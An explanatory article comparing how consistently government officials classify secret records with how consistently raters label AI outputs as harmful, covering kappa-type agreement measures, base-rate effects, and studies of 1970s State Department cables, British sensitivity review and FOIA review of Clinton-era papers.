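# Agreement among officials on classified material and among raters of harmful AI outputs

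## The two kinds of label and how agreement is measured

A security classification is a government official's decision that a document needs a particular level of protection. A safety label is a rater's judgement that a prompt to an AI system, or the system's output, is harmful or safe. Developers use safety labels to train and test their models. Officials and raters work under different rules and see very different texts, but both estimate the damage a text might do, and members of each group often disagree with one another.

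Inter-coder reliability is the extent to which people who independently judge the same items give them the same labels. Governments struggled with inconsistent secrecy decisions long before anyone rated chatbots, which raises the question of whether disagreement among officials predicts disagreement among raters. Answering it requires defining what each label records and what "predicts" means. Measures of agreement also need careful interpretation, because they are affected by several things besides agreement.

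### Security classification in the United States

Presidents have written more of the American rules on secrecy than Congress has. A table in the Congressional Research Service's *Classified Information Policy and Executive Order 13526* (2010) lists twenty executive orders between 1940 and 2009. Barack Obama signed the last of them, Executive Order 13526, on 29 December 2009, and it appears to still be in force in late 2026. The Information Security Oversight Office, the part of the National Archives that oversees the classification system, named it as the governing order in its *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (August 2025). Lauren Harper's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* (Knight First Amendment Institute, September 2026) still pointed readers to it.

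*Executive Order 13526* (Obama, 2009) defines three levels of classification by the harm that unauthorized disclosure would cause. Information is Confidential if an official can reasonably expect its disclosure to damage national security, Secret if the damage would be serious, and Top Secret if it would be exceptionally grave. The official must also be able to identify or describe the damage. The order gives no scale for measuring the damage. Harper calls the phrase "damage to the national security" vague and wants Congress to set up a task force to define it.

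Expected damage is one of four conditions for classifying information. The government must also own, produce or control the information; the person who classifies it must have the authority to do so; and it must fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence methods, foreign relations or the weak points of infrastructure. The categories exclude little. *Exemption 1*, a guide from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press for people who request records, describes a case in which a court held that "foreign activities of the United States" covered every photograph and video of Osama bin Laden's death and burial. Officials therefore exercise most of their judgment when they assess the expected damage.

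That test has several parts, and officials can disagree on any of them. *Information-Disclosure Risks and Benefits*, a chapter on classification practice from the years of Ronald Reagan's 1982 order, treats it as the hardest requirement to establish. An official first asks whether disclosure could damage national security at all, which presumably means naming the damage, and then whether it is reasonable to expect that damage. According to the chapter, officials in practice then weigh the damage against the benefit to the nation of making the information public, although the 1982 order did not require this. Two officials who agree on the danger might still disagree at this step because one of them values openness more. Obama's order provides for a similar weighing, but only in exceptional cases when information is being considered for declassification, and it reserves the decision for senior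 officials.

Some of the order's rules leave less to officials' judgement. The order presumes that disclosing foreign government information causes damage, so officials don't have to estimate the damage themselves. If they have significant doubt about whether to classify something, they should not classify it, and if they have significant doubt about the level, they should choose the lower one. This might bring two hesitant officials to the same answer, but it doesn't help a confident official and a hesitant one agree.

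The label can also depend on information outside the document. Items that are harmless individually may be classified as a set if together they reveal something new. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press cites ratings of the resources held by each of the Army's major combat units. Each rating was unclassified, but a court accepted that the full list would show the combat potential of the whole force. An official who knows of related information can therefore label a document differently from one who sees only the document.

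Few people may make a fresh decision of this kind. The order gives "original classification authority" to the President, the Vice President, agency heads and others whom the President designates, and officials to whom they delegate it in writing. This authority had 2,362 holders in fiscal year 2011, then the lowest number on record, according to infoDOCKET's *NARA’s Information Security Oversight Office Releases 32nd Annual Report to the President* (2012). A much larger workforce does derivative classification, which means applying existing decisions to new documents. For example, someone who summarises a Secret report marks the summary Secret, and someone who writes about a listed subject looks up its level in a classification guide. Harper cites 58,501 original decisions and 49 million derivative ones in 2017, the last year with government-wide figures, or more than 800 derivative decisions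 for each original one.

The ratio matters for any study of agreement because two documents may have the same marking only because one official copied the other's decision, which is not evidence that two people would independently judge alike. But derivative classification sometimes requires judgment too. The Information Security Oversight Office examined nine classification guides in fiscal year 2024 and found at least one deficiency in eight of them. Three gave no specific reasons for classifying or were not authoritative enough, which left the decision to whoever was using the guide.

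### Declassification review

Classification is meant to be temporary, so the official who classifies a record also sets a date or event for its release, normally no more than 25 years away. Records of permanent historical value lose their classification automatically on 31 December of the year they turn 25, even if no one has reviewed them, unless the agency head exempts specific information. The nine grounds for exemption include exposing a human intelligence source, helping someone build weapons of mass destruction, weakening American codes, and seriously harming relations with a foreign government. Most exempt records come up for release again at 50 years, and a few can stay classified beyond 75.

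Declassification review is the later decision on whether a classified record can be released. Agencies review records as the deadlines approach, and members of the public can also request review of a particular document. A person whose request fails can ultimately appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, which is made up of senior officials from several departments. Before opening government records to the public, archives and departments also carry out sensitivity review, a check for information that must be withheld.

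The records of the 9/11 Commission are a current case. The Public Interest Declassification Board's *Annual Report to Congress for Calendar Year 2025* (2026) recommends two sets for priority release as the 25-year deadline nears: a 7,000-word summary of what the President's daily briefings had reported about al-Qaeda, and a collection of seventeen interview transcripts. *Declassifying High-Priority 9/11 Records* (brogers, 2026), posted on the Board's blog on 1 September, reported that both were before the appeals panel. The record of the interview with George W. Bush and Dick Cheney had been released in 2022, but the records of the interviews with Condoleezza Rice, George Tenet and several others had not been released by then.

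Most releases of once-secret records don't show that the official who opened the record disagreed with the official who classified it. The facts have aged, and the two officials apply different tests. The first asks whether disclosure "reasonably could be expected" to cause damage. To keep a record classified past 25 years, the agency must show that release "should clearly and demonstrably be expected" to do one of nine listed things, which is much harder. A clean measure of agreement needs two officials who apply the same test to the same record at about the same time, neither knowing the other's answer. Harper writes that the CIA not infrequently overrules the State Department's approval of a release. Those cases come closer to a clean measure, though the CIA knows what State decided.

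### Safety labels

An AI developer starts from a safety policy, a document that defines which outputs count as harmful. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which a rater reads a text, often a user's prompt and the model's response, and marks it safe or unsafe. Several raters may mark the same item. Developers increasingly use language models as raters too.

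A safety label can apply to the prompt, the response, or the whole exchange. If a user asks how to build a bomb and the model refuses, the prompt is dangerous but the response is fine. Oesterling and colleagues point out that many datasets show both parts but record only one label, and that raters sometimes judge the whole exchange even when told to judge only the response. BeaverTails, a widely used dataset, sorts prompt-response pairs by type of harm and gives each pair a single safe-or-unsafe label, so two raters who disagree may have been judging different things. WildGuardMix labels the prompt and the response separately.

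Developers may fine-tune a model (train it further) on labelled examples, or turn the labels into a reward signal, a score that training pushes the model to raise. They may also use the labels for a guardrail model, a text classifier that checks prompts or outputs and can stop those it predicts are unsafe. In testing, developers use the labels to count how often a new model produces something harmful. A careless or contested label can therefore affect what the model learns, what users see, and whether the developer thinks the model is ready.

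Most AI developers settle differences among raters by majority vote. After the vote, an item that split five raters three to two looks the same as one on which all five agreed. A classified document normally records only one official's decision, so it doesn't show whether other officials would have disagreed. To study disagreement in either system, researchers must obtain the separate judgements or arrange for people to make them.

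### Three senses of "predicts"

Disagreement among officials could predict disagreement among raters in any of these senses:

- Prediction of level: the two groups disagree about equally often. For instance, reviewers of old embassy files match on 85% of documents, and raters of chatbot answers turn out to match on about 85% too.
- Prediction of pattern: the same causes divide both groups. Officials split most where the wording of a rule is loosest, say, and so do raters.
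- Prediction of items: the same texts divide both groups. A page on the weak points of a city's water supply splits a panel of officials, and it also splits a panel of raters.

One of these can hold without the others. Officials might disagree about the names of old informants and raters about insults, for unrelated reasons, and the two groups might still show the same amount of disagreement. Or vague wording might cause disagreement in both groups, but one might disagree half as often because it is better trained. Testing prediction of items requires the most evidence, because both groups would have to judge the same texts. Prediction of level looks easiest to test because it only requires comparing two published numbers, but those numbers are less comparable than they seem.

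### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

In an invented example, two officials, A and B, read the same 100 documents and mark each one "protect" or "release". Both choose "protect" for 45 documents and "release" for another 45. Only A chooses "protect" for five documents, and only B does for the remaining five. Percent agreement, written Po, is the share of items on which the two give the same label. Here it is 90 out of 100, or 0.90.

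The trouble is that some agreement would occur even if neither official had read anything. Cohen's kappa (κ) corrects for this:

κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe)

Pe is the agreement expected if each official kept the same overall mix of labels but assigned them at random. Multiplying the two officials' shares for each label and adding the results gives Pe. Both chose "protect" half the time and "release" half the time, so Pe = 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.50. Kappa is then (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80, which means their agreement was 80% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that.

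The same officials now review a batch in which hardly anything is sensitive. Both protect 2 documents, both release 88, and, as before, each protects 5 that the other releases. Percent agreement is still 0.90. But each official now chooses "protect" 7% of the time and "release" 93%, so Pe = 0.07 × 0.07 + 0.93 × 0.93, or about 0.87. Kappa drops to (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23, even though the number of disagreements is the same.

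### More judges, ordered levels and missing labels

Cohen's kappa covers two judges and treats every disagreement alike. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for larger panels. For each item, it finds the share of all possible pairs of raters that agree. If four raters out of five say "harmful", six of the ten pairs agree, so the item scores 0.6. The average score over all items replaces Po. To get Pe, one pools the labels from all the raters, squares each label's share of the total and adds up the squares. The statistician Kilem Li Gwet notes in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008) that Fleiss' kappa generalises Scott's pi, an older two-judge measure, rather than Cohen's kappa. Scott's pi and Cohen's kappa differ only when the two judges use the labels at different rates.

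Weighted kappa is for labels with an order. Confidential against Secret is a smaller quarrel than Confidential against Top Secret, and weighted kappa charges less for it:

weighted κ = 1 − (observed weighted disagreement) / (weighted disagreement expected by chance)

Suppose two officials sort 100 documents into the three levels and agree on 80. Each uses Confidential 35 times, Secret 30 and Top Secret 35. Ordinary kappa is 0.70, however far apart their labels are on the other 20 documents. If a two-step disagreement counts twice as much as a one-step disagreement, weighted kappa is 0.78 when all 20 disagreements are one step apart and 0.56 when all 20 are between Confidential and Top Secret. The analyst chooses these weights, and different weights would give different figures.

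Krippendorff's alpha is also based on disagreement. It is defined as α = 1 − Do/De, where Do is the observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges, ordered labels and missing labels, so it suits large datasets in which each rater has seen only part of the data. In the examples above, with two judges and two labels, alpha is 0.80 for the first batch and 0.24 for the second, very close to Cohen's kappa. Alpha and Fleiss' kappa therefore have the same problem as Cohen's kappa with the second batch.

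### What a rare label does to kappa

The share of items that carry a given label is its base rate. Gwet uses a table of 125 cases to show how much a lopsided base rate can affect these measures. Two raters both say "plus" in 118 cases and disagree on the other seven. They agree on 94.4% of cases, yet Scott's pi is −0.03, which is nominally worse than chance.

Gwet argues that kappa and pi misjudge how much agreement is due to chance. They treat all agreement on a common label as if chance could have produced it, when the raters may simply have recognised something common. Gwet proposes another coefficient, AC1, which has the same form as kappa but a different Pe. With two labels, if p is the average share of items that the raters give one of them, then Pe = 2p(1 − p). Gwet assumes that a rater sometimes knows the answer and sometimes guesses, that a guess matches the other rater's label half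 the time, and that very uneven use of the labels is a sign of little guessing. For the dull batch, p is 0.07, Pe is about 0.13, and AC1 is 0.885, compared with a kappa of 0.23. For the balanced batch, both coefficients are 0.80.

Gwet's formulas also make it possible to hold the judges' skill fixed and vary only the material. Let two officials each be right 95% of the time, on sensitive and harmless documents alike, and let their mistakes be unrelated. Then:

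| Share of documents that need protection | Percent agreement | Cohen's κ | AC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90.5% | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 5% | 90.5% | 0.45 | 0.89 |
| 1% | 90.5% | 0.14 | 0.89 |

The officials are exactly the same in every row, but anyone who saw only the kappas would think they were three different pairs, one excellent and one close to useless.

Kappa can still be the better measure. In the dull batch, at least one official wanted to protect each of 12 documents, but both wanted to protect only 2 of them. If the purpose is to find the few documents that matter, the officials did badly together, and a kappa of 0.23 reflects that much better than an AC1 of 0.885. Gwet's model also assumes that a rater who is certain is always right, so two certain raters can never disagree. That assumption fits this subject poorly, because officials from different agencies can be certain and still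 reach opposite answers, as can raters with different views of what is offensive.

Kappa also depends on the number of labels. If two judges use two labels equally often, 80% agreement gives a kappa of 0.60. With four labels used equally often, the same agreement gives 0.73, because chance matches are rarer. Kappas from studies in which officials mark records as open, Confidential, Secret or Top Secret are therefore not directly comparable with those from studies in which raters mark a chatbot's answers as safe or unsafe. Having four labels also gives judges more ways to disagree.

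The choice of items also affects measured agreement. If a researcher builds a test set that is half harmful and half safe, that choice fixes the base rate, and the top row of the table applies. A sample of ordinary traffic, where harmful texts may be rare, is closer to the bottom row. A set of only borderline cases will show low agreement on any measure, because people agree mostly on clear cases. For all these reasons, a kappa from a set of government records cannot be compared directly with one from a set of AI outputs, and a match between them would be weak evidence for prediction of level. When a study publishes its full table of counts, readers can calculate all of these coefficients themselves. Studies often omit the table, and sometimes they report no coefficient either. The best-known study of diplomatic cables, for example, reports no kappa for the officials who classified them.

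### Agreement, correctness and verbal scales

None of these numbers measures whether the judges are right. Two officials who both follow an overcautious guide can agree on every document and still keep harmless ones secret. Disagreement does reveal errors if each document has one correct label. In that case, A or B was wrong on each of the ten documents they labeled differently, so their average accuracy cannot exceed 95%.

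Correctness is hard to check because both kinds of label are forecasts. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press quotes a court's remark that any official statement of threatened harm "will always be speculative to some extent". If a document stays secret or a filter blocks a chatbot's answer, the forecast is never tested. In practice, researchers measure accuracy against other people's judgement, such as an expert's label or the majority view of a panel. Accuracy can also mislead when one label is much rarer than the other. If 7 documents in 100 are sensitive, an official who releases everything is right 93% of the time. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the share of sensitive items judged correctly and the share of non-sensitive items judged correctly. The official who releases everything scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second, which averages to 0.5, the score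 expected from guessing between two labels.

Studies often report a kappa together with a word such as "moderate". These words come mostly from a scale that the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch published in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 is substantial and anything higher is almost perfect. Landis and Koch called the divisions arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised alpha, advised researchers to rely on results of 0.80 or more and to draw only tentative conclusions from those between 0.667 and 0.80. A kappa of 0.70 is therefore "substantial" on Landis and Koch's scale but supports only tentative conclusions by Krippendorff's standard. Landis and Koch's scale also doesn't account for base rates. It rates the agreement between the two officials in the table as almost perfect in the first row, moderate in the second and slight in the third, although both officials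 are right 95% of the time in every row.

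## What a million diplomatic cables show about consistency

After the US National Archives released the State Department's electronic cables from the 1970s, researchers could compare large numbers of secrecy decisions with the texts they applied to. In *Using Artificial Intelligence to Identify State Secrets*, Souza, Coelho and colleagues (2016) trained a program on 981,083 of these cables to predict the label officials had given each one. Its predictions matched the officials' labels far more often than chance. But each cable had only one label, so the study measured how well a program reproduces single decisions, not how often two officials agree. The researchers wrote that they had "yet to see a single controlled experiment" on that question.

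### The cables and the program

The official who drafted a cable gave it one of four labels. Of the cables the researchers used, 368,043 were Unclassified, 280,251 Limited Official Use, 270,477 Confidential and 62,312 Secret. The collection contains no Top Secret cables.

The program used six kinds of information: the message text, the subject line, the keywords and the subject tags that officials had assigned, the sender and recipient, and the State Department office responsible. All of it would have existed before the cable was sent. The program counted how often each common word appeared in the text and ignored word order. The researchers tried twelve algorithms and combined seven of them in a vote in which two counted double. They trained this ensemble on two thirds of the cables and tested it on the remaining third, then rotated the thirds so that every cable was tested once.

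The sample isn't representative of what diplomats wrote. Archivists had already discarded many routine records on visas, personnel and finance. Another 410,539 cables were still withheld, often because they contained personal information. A further 119,744 had an error message in place of their text, and Secret cables were more than three times as likely to be missing as Unclassified or Limited Official Use ones. The researchers also dropped cables with blank fields, most of which were Unclassified. This reduced the Unclassified share from half of the released cables to 38% of those in the experiment. Souza and colleagues expected a complete set would have made the program more accurate. It might also have included more cables that officials would disagree about.

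### How often the program matched the officials

The researchers separated open from restricted cables in four ways. The table gives the results, with U for Unclassified, L for Limited Official Use, C for Confidential and S for Secret. Recall is the share of a group's cables that the program put in that group. The kappas are not in the paper but can be calculated from its recalls and counts.

| Task | Share of cables in the restricted group | Accuracy | Recall, open group | Recall, restricted group | Program–official κ |
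|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| U against L, C, S | 62% | 87% | 81% | 90% | 0.71 |
| U, L against C, S | 34% | 87% | 92% | 78% | 0.71 |
| U, L, C against S | 6% | 96.6% | 99% | 62% | 0.68 |
| U against C, S (L left out) | 47% | 92.9% | 94% | 92% | 0.86 |

The paper's headline claim is that the program identified 90% of classified cables with fewer than 11% false positives. This comes from the first row, which counts Limited Official Use as classified even though it was not a security classification. The 11% is the share of flagged cables that were Unclassified. The program wrongly flagged 19% of all Unclassified cables. When only Confidential and Secret count as classified, it found 78% of classified cables, or 92% after the researchers removed the Limited Official Use cables from the exercise.

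The third row has the highest accuracy and the lowest kappa. Officials marked 62,312 cables Secret, and the program found 62% of these, or about 38,600. It also flagged 1% of the other 918,771, or about 9,200. So the program called 4.87% of all cables Secret, while officials had called 6.35% Secret. The calculation then goes:

Po = (38,600 + 909,600) / 981,083 ≈ 0.9665

Pe = 0.0635 × 0.0487 + 0.9365 × 0.9513 ≈ 0.8939

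κ = (0.9665 − 0.8939) / (1 − 0.8939) ≈ 0.68

The 96.6% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that never labeled a cable Secret would have been right 93.6% of the time. Kappa is low here partly because Secret cables are rare; Gwet's AC1 would be 0.96 on the same counts. But rarity doesn't fully explain it, since balanced accuracy, the average of the two recalls, is also lowest on this task. It is about 0.81, compared with 0.93 when the program only had to separate Unclassified cables from Confidential and Secret ones.

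### Limited Official Use

Almost three in ten of the cables were marked Limited Official Use, a label that had no definition. In contrast, the executive order then in force defined Secret and Confidential by the damage expected from disclosure, as Obama's order does. When George W. Bush's administration later tried to define a similar category, the government's leading expert on freedom of information said it was almost harder to think of information outside the definition than inside it.

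Souza and colleagues attribute much of the program's difficulty to the label Limited Official Use. Kappa is 0.71 whether cables with that label are counted as restricted or as open, and it rises to 0.86 when they are excluded. The researchers doubted that any machine learning method could identify the category accurately. If they are right, the cables are early evidence that loose wording makes judgements inconsistent, and it might also lead raters of AI outputs to disagree.

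The evidence that the missing definition caused inconsistency is weaker than it first appears, because removing the middle of any ordered scale makes the ends easier to tell apart, even if the middle is perfectly defined. Confidential and Secret were both defined, yet the program was no better at separating them. It missed 38% of Secret cables, probably partly because it had so few to learn from. A direct test would give several officials the same borderline cables, once with a definition and once without.

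### Why this is not agreement between officials

The kappa of 0.86 doesn't show that officials agreed very well with one another. One of the two "judges" is a program built from the past choices of many officials, and it could get the same score at very different levels of agreement among them.

The table below uses invented figures. In each row, the program matches 93% of officials' labels, which is about the rate it achieved when separating Unclassified cables from Confidential and Secret ones. The last column shows how often two officials would agree if both labelled the same cables.

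| How officials decide | Program matches official | Two officials match |
|---|---|---|
| They always agree, but 7% of their answers depend on context that the program lacks | 93% | 100% |
| They all agree on 86% of cables and toss a coin for the rest | 93% | 93% |
| Each departs from a common standard on a random 7% of cables | 93% | 87% |
| Two embassies have opposite habits on 40% of cables; the program learns both, but lacks the context for 7% | 93% | 60% |

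The last case is the most worrying, because the program was given the sender of each cable. If Cairo always restricted reports on some subject and Bonn never did, the program could learn both habits and score well, even though officials at the two embassies would disagree about every such report. The paper's results for single features suggest that such habits don't explain most of the program's score. On the first task, the sender and recipient fields alone give a kappa of only about 0.16, whereas the message text alone gives about 0.66. But the text of a cable often reveals where it came from, so an embassy's habits could also affect the 0.66 figure.

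The data also give some support to the first row. Souza and colleagues note that a booking for an ordinary-looking trip may be sensitive because of who is travelling and why, which a program can't work out from the words. When a program misses a cable like that, the officials who knew about the trip may all have agreed that it was sensitive.

As of late 2026, no one appears to have published the test that would settle the matter, in which serving American officials classify the same documents without seeing one another's answers. Souza and colleagues called for "rigorous, double-blind testing" of how consistently people classify and declassify documents, and they described the review of Hillary Clinton's emails as at best a flawed natural experiment in agreement. The question came up at a 2016 conference on the Freedom of Information Act, according to the endnotes of *The Declassification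 Engine* (Connelly, 2023), a later book by the historian on the team. One panellist, the founding director of the National Archives' Office of Government Information Services, eventually agreed that it would be a "fascinating study", but none of the panel could explain why no one had done it. The endnotes cite the 2016 paper for the book's own experiment on classification.

### Does consistency set a ceiling?

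Souza and colleagues argue that a program trained on labels "cannot be more accurate than the intrinsic consistency of the data allows", so if officials make mistakes or disagree, the program must make errors too. If this were right, and if "consistency" meant agreement between officials, the program's score would be useful after all, because officials would have to agree with one another at least as often as the program agreed with them.

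Some research on other kinds of text supports a similar ceiling. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (2016) compared programs with the people who had labelled tweets as positive, negative or neutral in thirteen languages. Its main hypothesis was that agreement between people approximates an upper bound on a program's performance. For Albanian and Spanish, the program's agreement with people and people's agreement with one another were both barely better than chance.

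In general, however, a program can match officials more often than they match each other, so their agreement isn't a ceiling on its performance. Suppose that 90% of the officials who might have drafted a cable would protect it and 10% would not. A program that answers "protect" matches a randomly chosen official 90% of the time. Two randomly chosen officials match only when both would protect it or both would not, which happens 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. If a share p of officials favours the majority answer, the best program matches an official with probability p, and two officials match with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is never higher than p. For officials drawn from the same pool, agreement is therefore closer to a floor on the best possible program's performance.

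A program can do better still if all its labels come from one source. *Window Stacking Meta-Models for Clinical EEG Classification* (2024) trained models to classify recordings of brain activity as normal or abnormal. On one dataset, the models matched the labels more often than specialists usually match each other, because a single team had supplied the labels and the models had learned that team's judgement. On a second dataset, where the researchers expected the usual ceiling to apply, the models came close to the top of the 82% to 88% range reported for specialists. Richie, Grover and Tsui state in the title of a 2022 simulation study, cited in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation* (2026), that agreement between annotators "is not the ceiling of machine learning performance".

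A program can predict labels only as well as the information it receives allows. But predictable labels can still be wrong. If every embassy stamped Secret on harmless hotel bookings for senior envoys, a program could learn to predict those labels perfectly, even though all of them would be wrong. In *Book Review*, a critical review of Connelly's book, government cybersecurity lawyer Terence Check raises a similar worry about the team's data. Check asks whether using a few declassified collections might have slanted the results, and compares this to training a facial recognition system only on police mugshots.

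In their 2016 paper, Souza and colleagues suggest that a program could give each new cable a default classification, which the sender would have to override by hand. They expected the system to correct itself as people found its errors. It would probably make officials' labels more uniform, but some of the new agreement would come from officials accepting the default. The defaults would also include any bias the officials already shared.

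### Cables on which the program and the officials differed

The ceiling applies only to matching the recorded labels. If officials' mistakes are scattered, a program can learn the general pattern and correctly label a cable that an official mislabeled. Souza and colleagues examined the mismatches and found several kinds of error.

In hundreds of cases, the database listed a cable as Unclassified when it had been classified. One cable described how sensitive Japan's government was about American inspection of its nuclear facilities, and the cable's text showed that it had been Confidential. Filing errors like this lower the kappa between program and official, even though no official misjudged anything.

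Some cables reached Washington as Secret, and the State Department then sent them on to another post as Unclassified. One reported what Lebanese Christian leaders had said about ceasefire negotiations with the Palestine Liberation Organization. These cables are the closest the data comes to two judgements of the same text. They can't be used to calculate a kappa, because the second sender could presumably see the first label and may have changed it by mistake. The paper doesn't report how many cables were relabelled this way.

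Other cables had been Unclassified from the start, but experts with security clearances thought they would have been highly sensitive at the time. In one, American diplomats in Cyprus passed on what a confidential informant had told them about the kidnapping of the president's son.

There were also mistakes in the other direction, but they are hard to establish. A 1977 cable from Cairo, marked Secret and with the subject "Earth Station", reports a week's hotel reservation for a Mr. Young and a Dr. Nilson. The 2016 paper uses it as an example of context that a program can't see, since the visitors might have been on a sensitive mission. Connelly, who co-wrote that paper, lists the same cable as "almost certainly overclassified" in the endnotes to his 2023 book. The text of the cable doesn't settle which reading is right.

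The word SECRET appears at the end of the Cairo cable's text. Souza and colleagues describe removing punctuation and very common words, but they don't mention removing security markings. If the markings stayed in, the program may have flagged some misfiled cables because the true label was among the words it counted. It can't have relied on markings very often, since it found only 36% of Secret cables from the message text alone.

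The researchers also ran a small blind test. They removed the labels from cables on which the program and the official had differed and showed them to two experts, who sided with the program more often than with the official. In Fresh Air's *Is The U.S. Gov't Designating Too Many Documents As 'Classified'?* (2023), a radio interview, Connelly said that these colleagues held or had once held security clearances and were astonished by the result. The result suggests that many of the mismatches were officials' errors. But the paper doesn't report how many cables the experts judged, how often they sided with the program, or how often they agreed with each other. The last figure would have been the study's closest measure of agreement between officials, although the experts were judging decades-old cables that the researchers had picked because they were contested.

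### Is classification "almost random"?

According to Souza and colleagues, Clinton's defenders argued that what gets classified is "almost random". The team's summary for a general audience, Good Authority's *Here's what data science tells us about Hillary Clinton's emails*, lists testing this idea as the first of two goals. If officials had assigned labels completely at random, the program's kappa would have been about zero, but it was between 0.68 and 0.86.

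Much of the pattern is unsurprising. The American delegation to the strategic arms talks marked 671 of its 723 cables to the State Department Secret, while only 5 of 4,213 cables with the keyword "meats" were Secret. The proportion of Secret cables barely changed when Jimmy Carter, who had promised a more open foreign policy, replaced Gerald Ford, whose secretary of state was Henry Kissinger. Gill and Spirling (2014), in *Dimensions of Diplomacy*, found similar regularities in about 163,000 cables from 2005 to 2010 that WikiLeaks had published. Officials were much more likely to restrict cables about arms control than cables about travel. Within a given topic, they tended to restrict cables that reported private meetings with foreign officials. These cables leaked without government censorship, so the pattern can't result from what reviewers chose to release, although the leak was probably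 not a random sample either.

The sceptics still have a case. Aftergood (2011), writing about secrecy under Barack Obama, argues that the governing principles are too broad for officials to know clearly what to classify, so bureaucratic self-interest and public controversy are apt to influence their decisions. Those influences are systematic, so a program could learn them. In the 1970s cables, the State Department's special designations for messages involving its most senior officials were among the strongest signs of a Secret label. In one such group, 87% of the cables were Secret. Souza and colleagues thought that senior officials were seeking special protection for their own communications, though those messages may really have been more dangerous to release.

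In the preface to the book, which the publisher reprinted in *From the Page*, Connelly (2023) sets out three possibilities: officials follow the official rules, they follow unwritten rules that serve their own interests, or the system is so dysfunctional as to be random. A high kappa between program and official is evidence against randomness, but it can't show which set of rules officials follow.

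An accuracy of 93% still leaves room for a good deal of guesswork on borderline cables. Officials could have tossed a coin for 14% of the cables and been perfectly predictable on the rest. With the Limited Official Use cables included, accuracy falls to 87%, and the share decided by coin toss could be as high as 26%. Overall accuracy can hide much of this guesswork because it also counts easy distinctions, such as telling cables about arms talks from cables about meat. Cables about missiles were harder to predict, with officials marking 1,069 of 2,336 Secret and giving the rest a lower label. The cables may have differed in ways that justified the split, or another official might have marked a different set Secret.

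## Kappa results when reviewers judge the same government records

No one appears to have given the same cables to several American officials, but researchers have run that kind of test on other government records in at least two studies, calculating kappa from independent reviews of the same material. One study used British records on international activities, and the other used papers from Bill Clinton's White House. The kappas ranged from 0.44 to 0.67. Reviewers in these studies were not asked to assign security classifications, so the figures are informative about secrecy decisions only to the extent that the tasks are similar.

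### British records on international activities

British government records normally go to the public archives after 20 years. Reviewers first check each one for information that the Freedom of Information Act 2000 allows the government to withhold, and fifteen of the Act's exemptions can apply to records that old. In *Towards a Classifier for Digital Sensitivity Review* (2014), McDonald, Macdonald and colleagues set out to build a program to help with this work, and they needed people's judgements of real records to train it.

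Seventeen assessors each judged a share of 1,111 records. Twelve of them worked in government departments and had experience of sensitivity review. Each assessor received a guidance document and made at least 50 initial judgements to get used to the material. For each record, they decided whether the government would withhold anything in it under section 27 of the Act, which protects international relations, or section 40, which protects personal information. The four possible labels were not sensitive, sensitive under section 27, sensitive under section 40, and sensitive under both.

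Two assessors judged each of 150 records, and Cohen's kappa was 0.5525. Four assessors judged each of 50 records, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.4414. Both figures count as moderate on Landis and Koch's scale, but both are below the 0.667 that Krippendorff required for even tentative conclusions.

Percent agreement can be estimated from the paper's other numbers, though the paper doesn't report it. Across the whole collection, 104 records were sensitive under section 27 and 86 under section 40, so between 9% and 17% of records were sensitive, depending on how many fell under both. If the records with two judgements had a similar mix, a kappa of 0.55 means the assessors agreed on roughly 87% to 92% of them. Much of that agreement would have been on records that weren't sensitive.

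The lower kappa for four assessors doesn't show that larger panels agree less. Fleiss' kappa averages over pairs of assessors, so adding assessors doesn't automatically lower it. The 50 records probably included only five to nine sensitive ones, so a few unusual cases could have changed the result a lot. Even with 150 records, a rough 95% confidence interval is about 0.37 to 0.73, and it would be wider if the share of sensitive records were at the low end of the estimate.

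The paper doesn't give separate kappas for international relations and personal information, so it doesn't show whether international relations divided the assessors more. The program was less accurate on international relations, with a balanced accuracy of 0.62 compared with 0.74 for personal information. That might be because diplomatic harm is harder to judge, or because personal details are easier to spot from the text.

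McDonald and colleagues note that the level of agreement in routine paper review is unknown, because normally only one person judges each record. Experienced reviewers had presumably been disagreeing for years. The team planned to have assessors revisit the disputed records, which might have shown how many disagreements were careless mistakes.

### Two attorneys and the Clinton papers

The American Freedom of Information Act lets agencies withhold some internal advice under the "deliberative process privilege", which is meant to let officials speak frankly before a decision. To qualify, a passage must come before the decision and form part of the discussion that led to it, as a recommendation or an opinion does. Plain facts usually don't qualify. In *Providing More Efficient Access To Government Records*, Baron, Sayed and Oard (2021) tested whether programs could find such passages.

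Most of their material came from the files of Elena Kagan, now a Supreme Court justice, who worked on domestic policy in Clinton's White House. Baron, an attorney who specialises in this law, labelled all of it as Reviewer A. A senior government attorney, Reviewer B, independently labelled one batch of 447 paragraphs on subjects such as school vouchers, climate change and drug testing. Their decisions on that batch were:

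| | B would release | B would withhold | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A would release | 212 | 69 | 281 |
| A would withhold | 6 | 160 | 166 |
| Total | 218 | 229 | 447 |

Kappa follows from the table:

Po = (212 + 160) / 447 ≈ 0.832

Pe = (281/447 × 218/447) + (166/447 × 229/447) ≈ 0.497

κ = (0.832 − 0.497) / (1 − 0.497) ≈ 0.67

This is higher than either British kappa, but estimated percent agreement was lower for the attorneys (83%) than for pairs of British assessors (about 87% to 92%). The attorneys' labels were almost evenly split, while most of the British records were not sensitive, so chance agreement was much higher in the British study. These figures don't make clear which group was more consistent.

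Of the attorneys' 75 disagreements, 69 were over paragraphs that B would withhold and A would release. If both had applied the same standard and made occasional slips, the disagreements should have split about evenly. B withheld 51% of the paragraphs and A withheld 37%. With rates that far apart, kappa could not have exceeded 0.72 even if B had withheld every paragraph that A did. B withheld 160 of the 166 paragraphs that A withheld, so the two mostly agreed on the strongest candidates, but B had a lower threshold for withholding.

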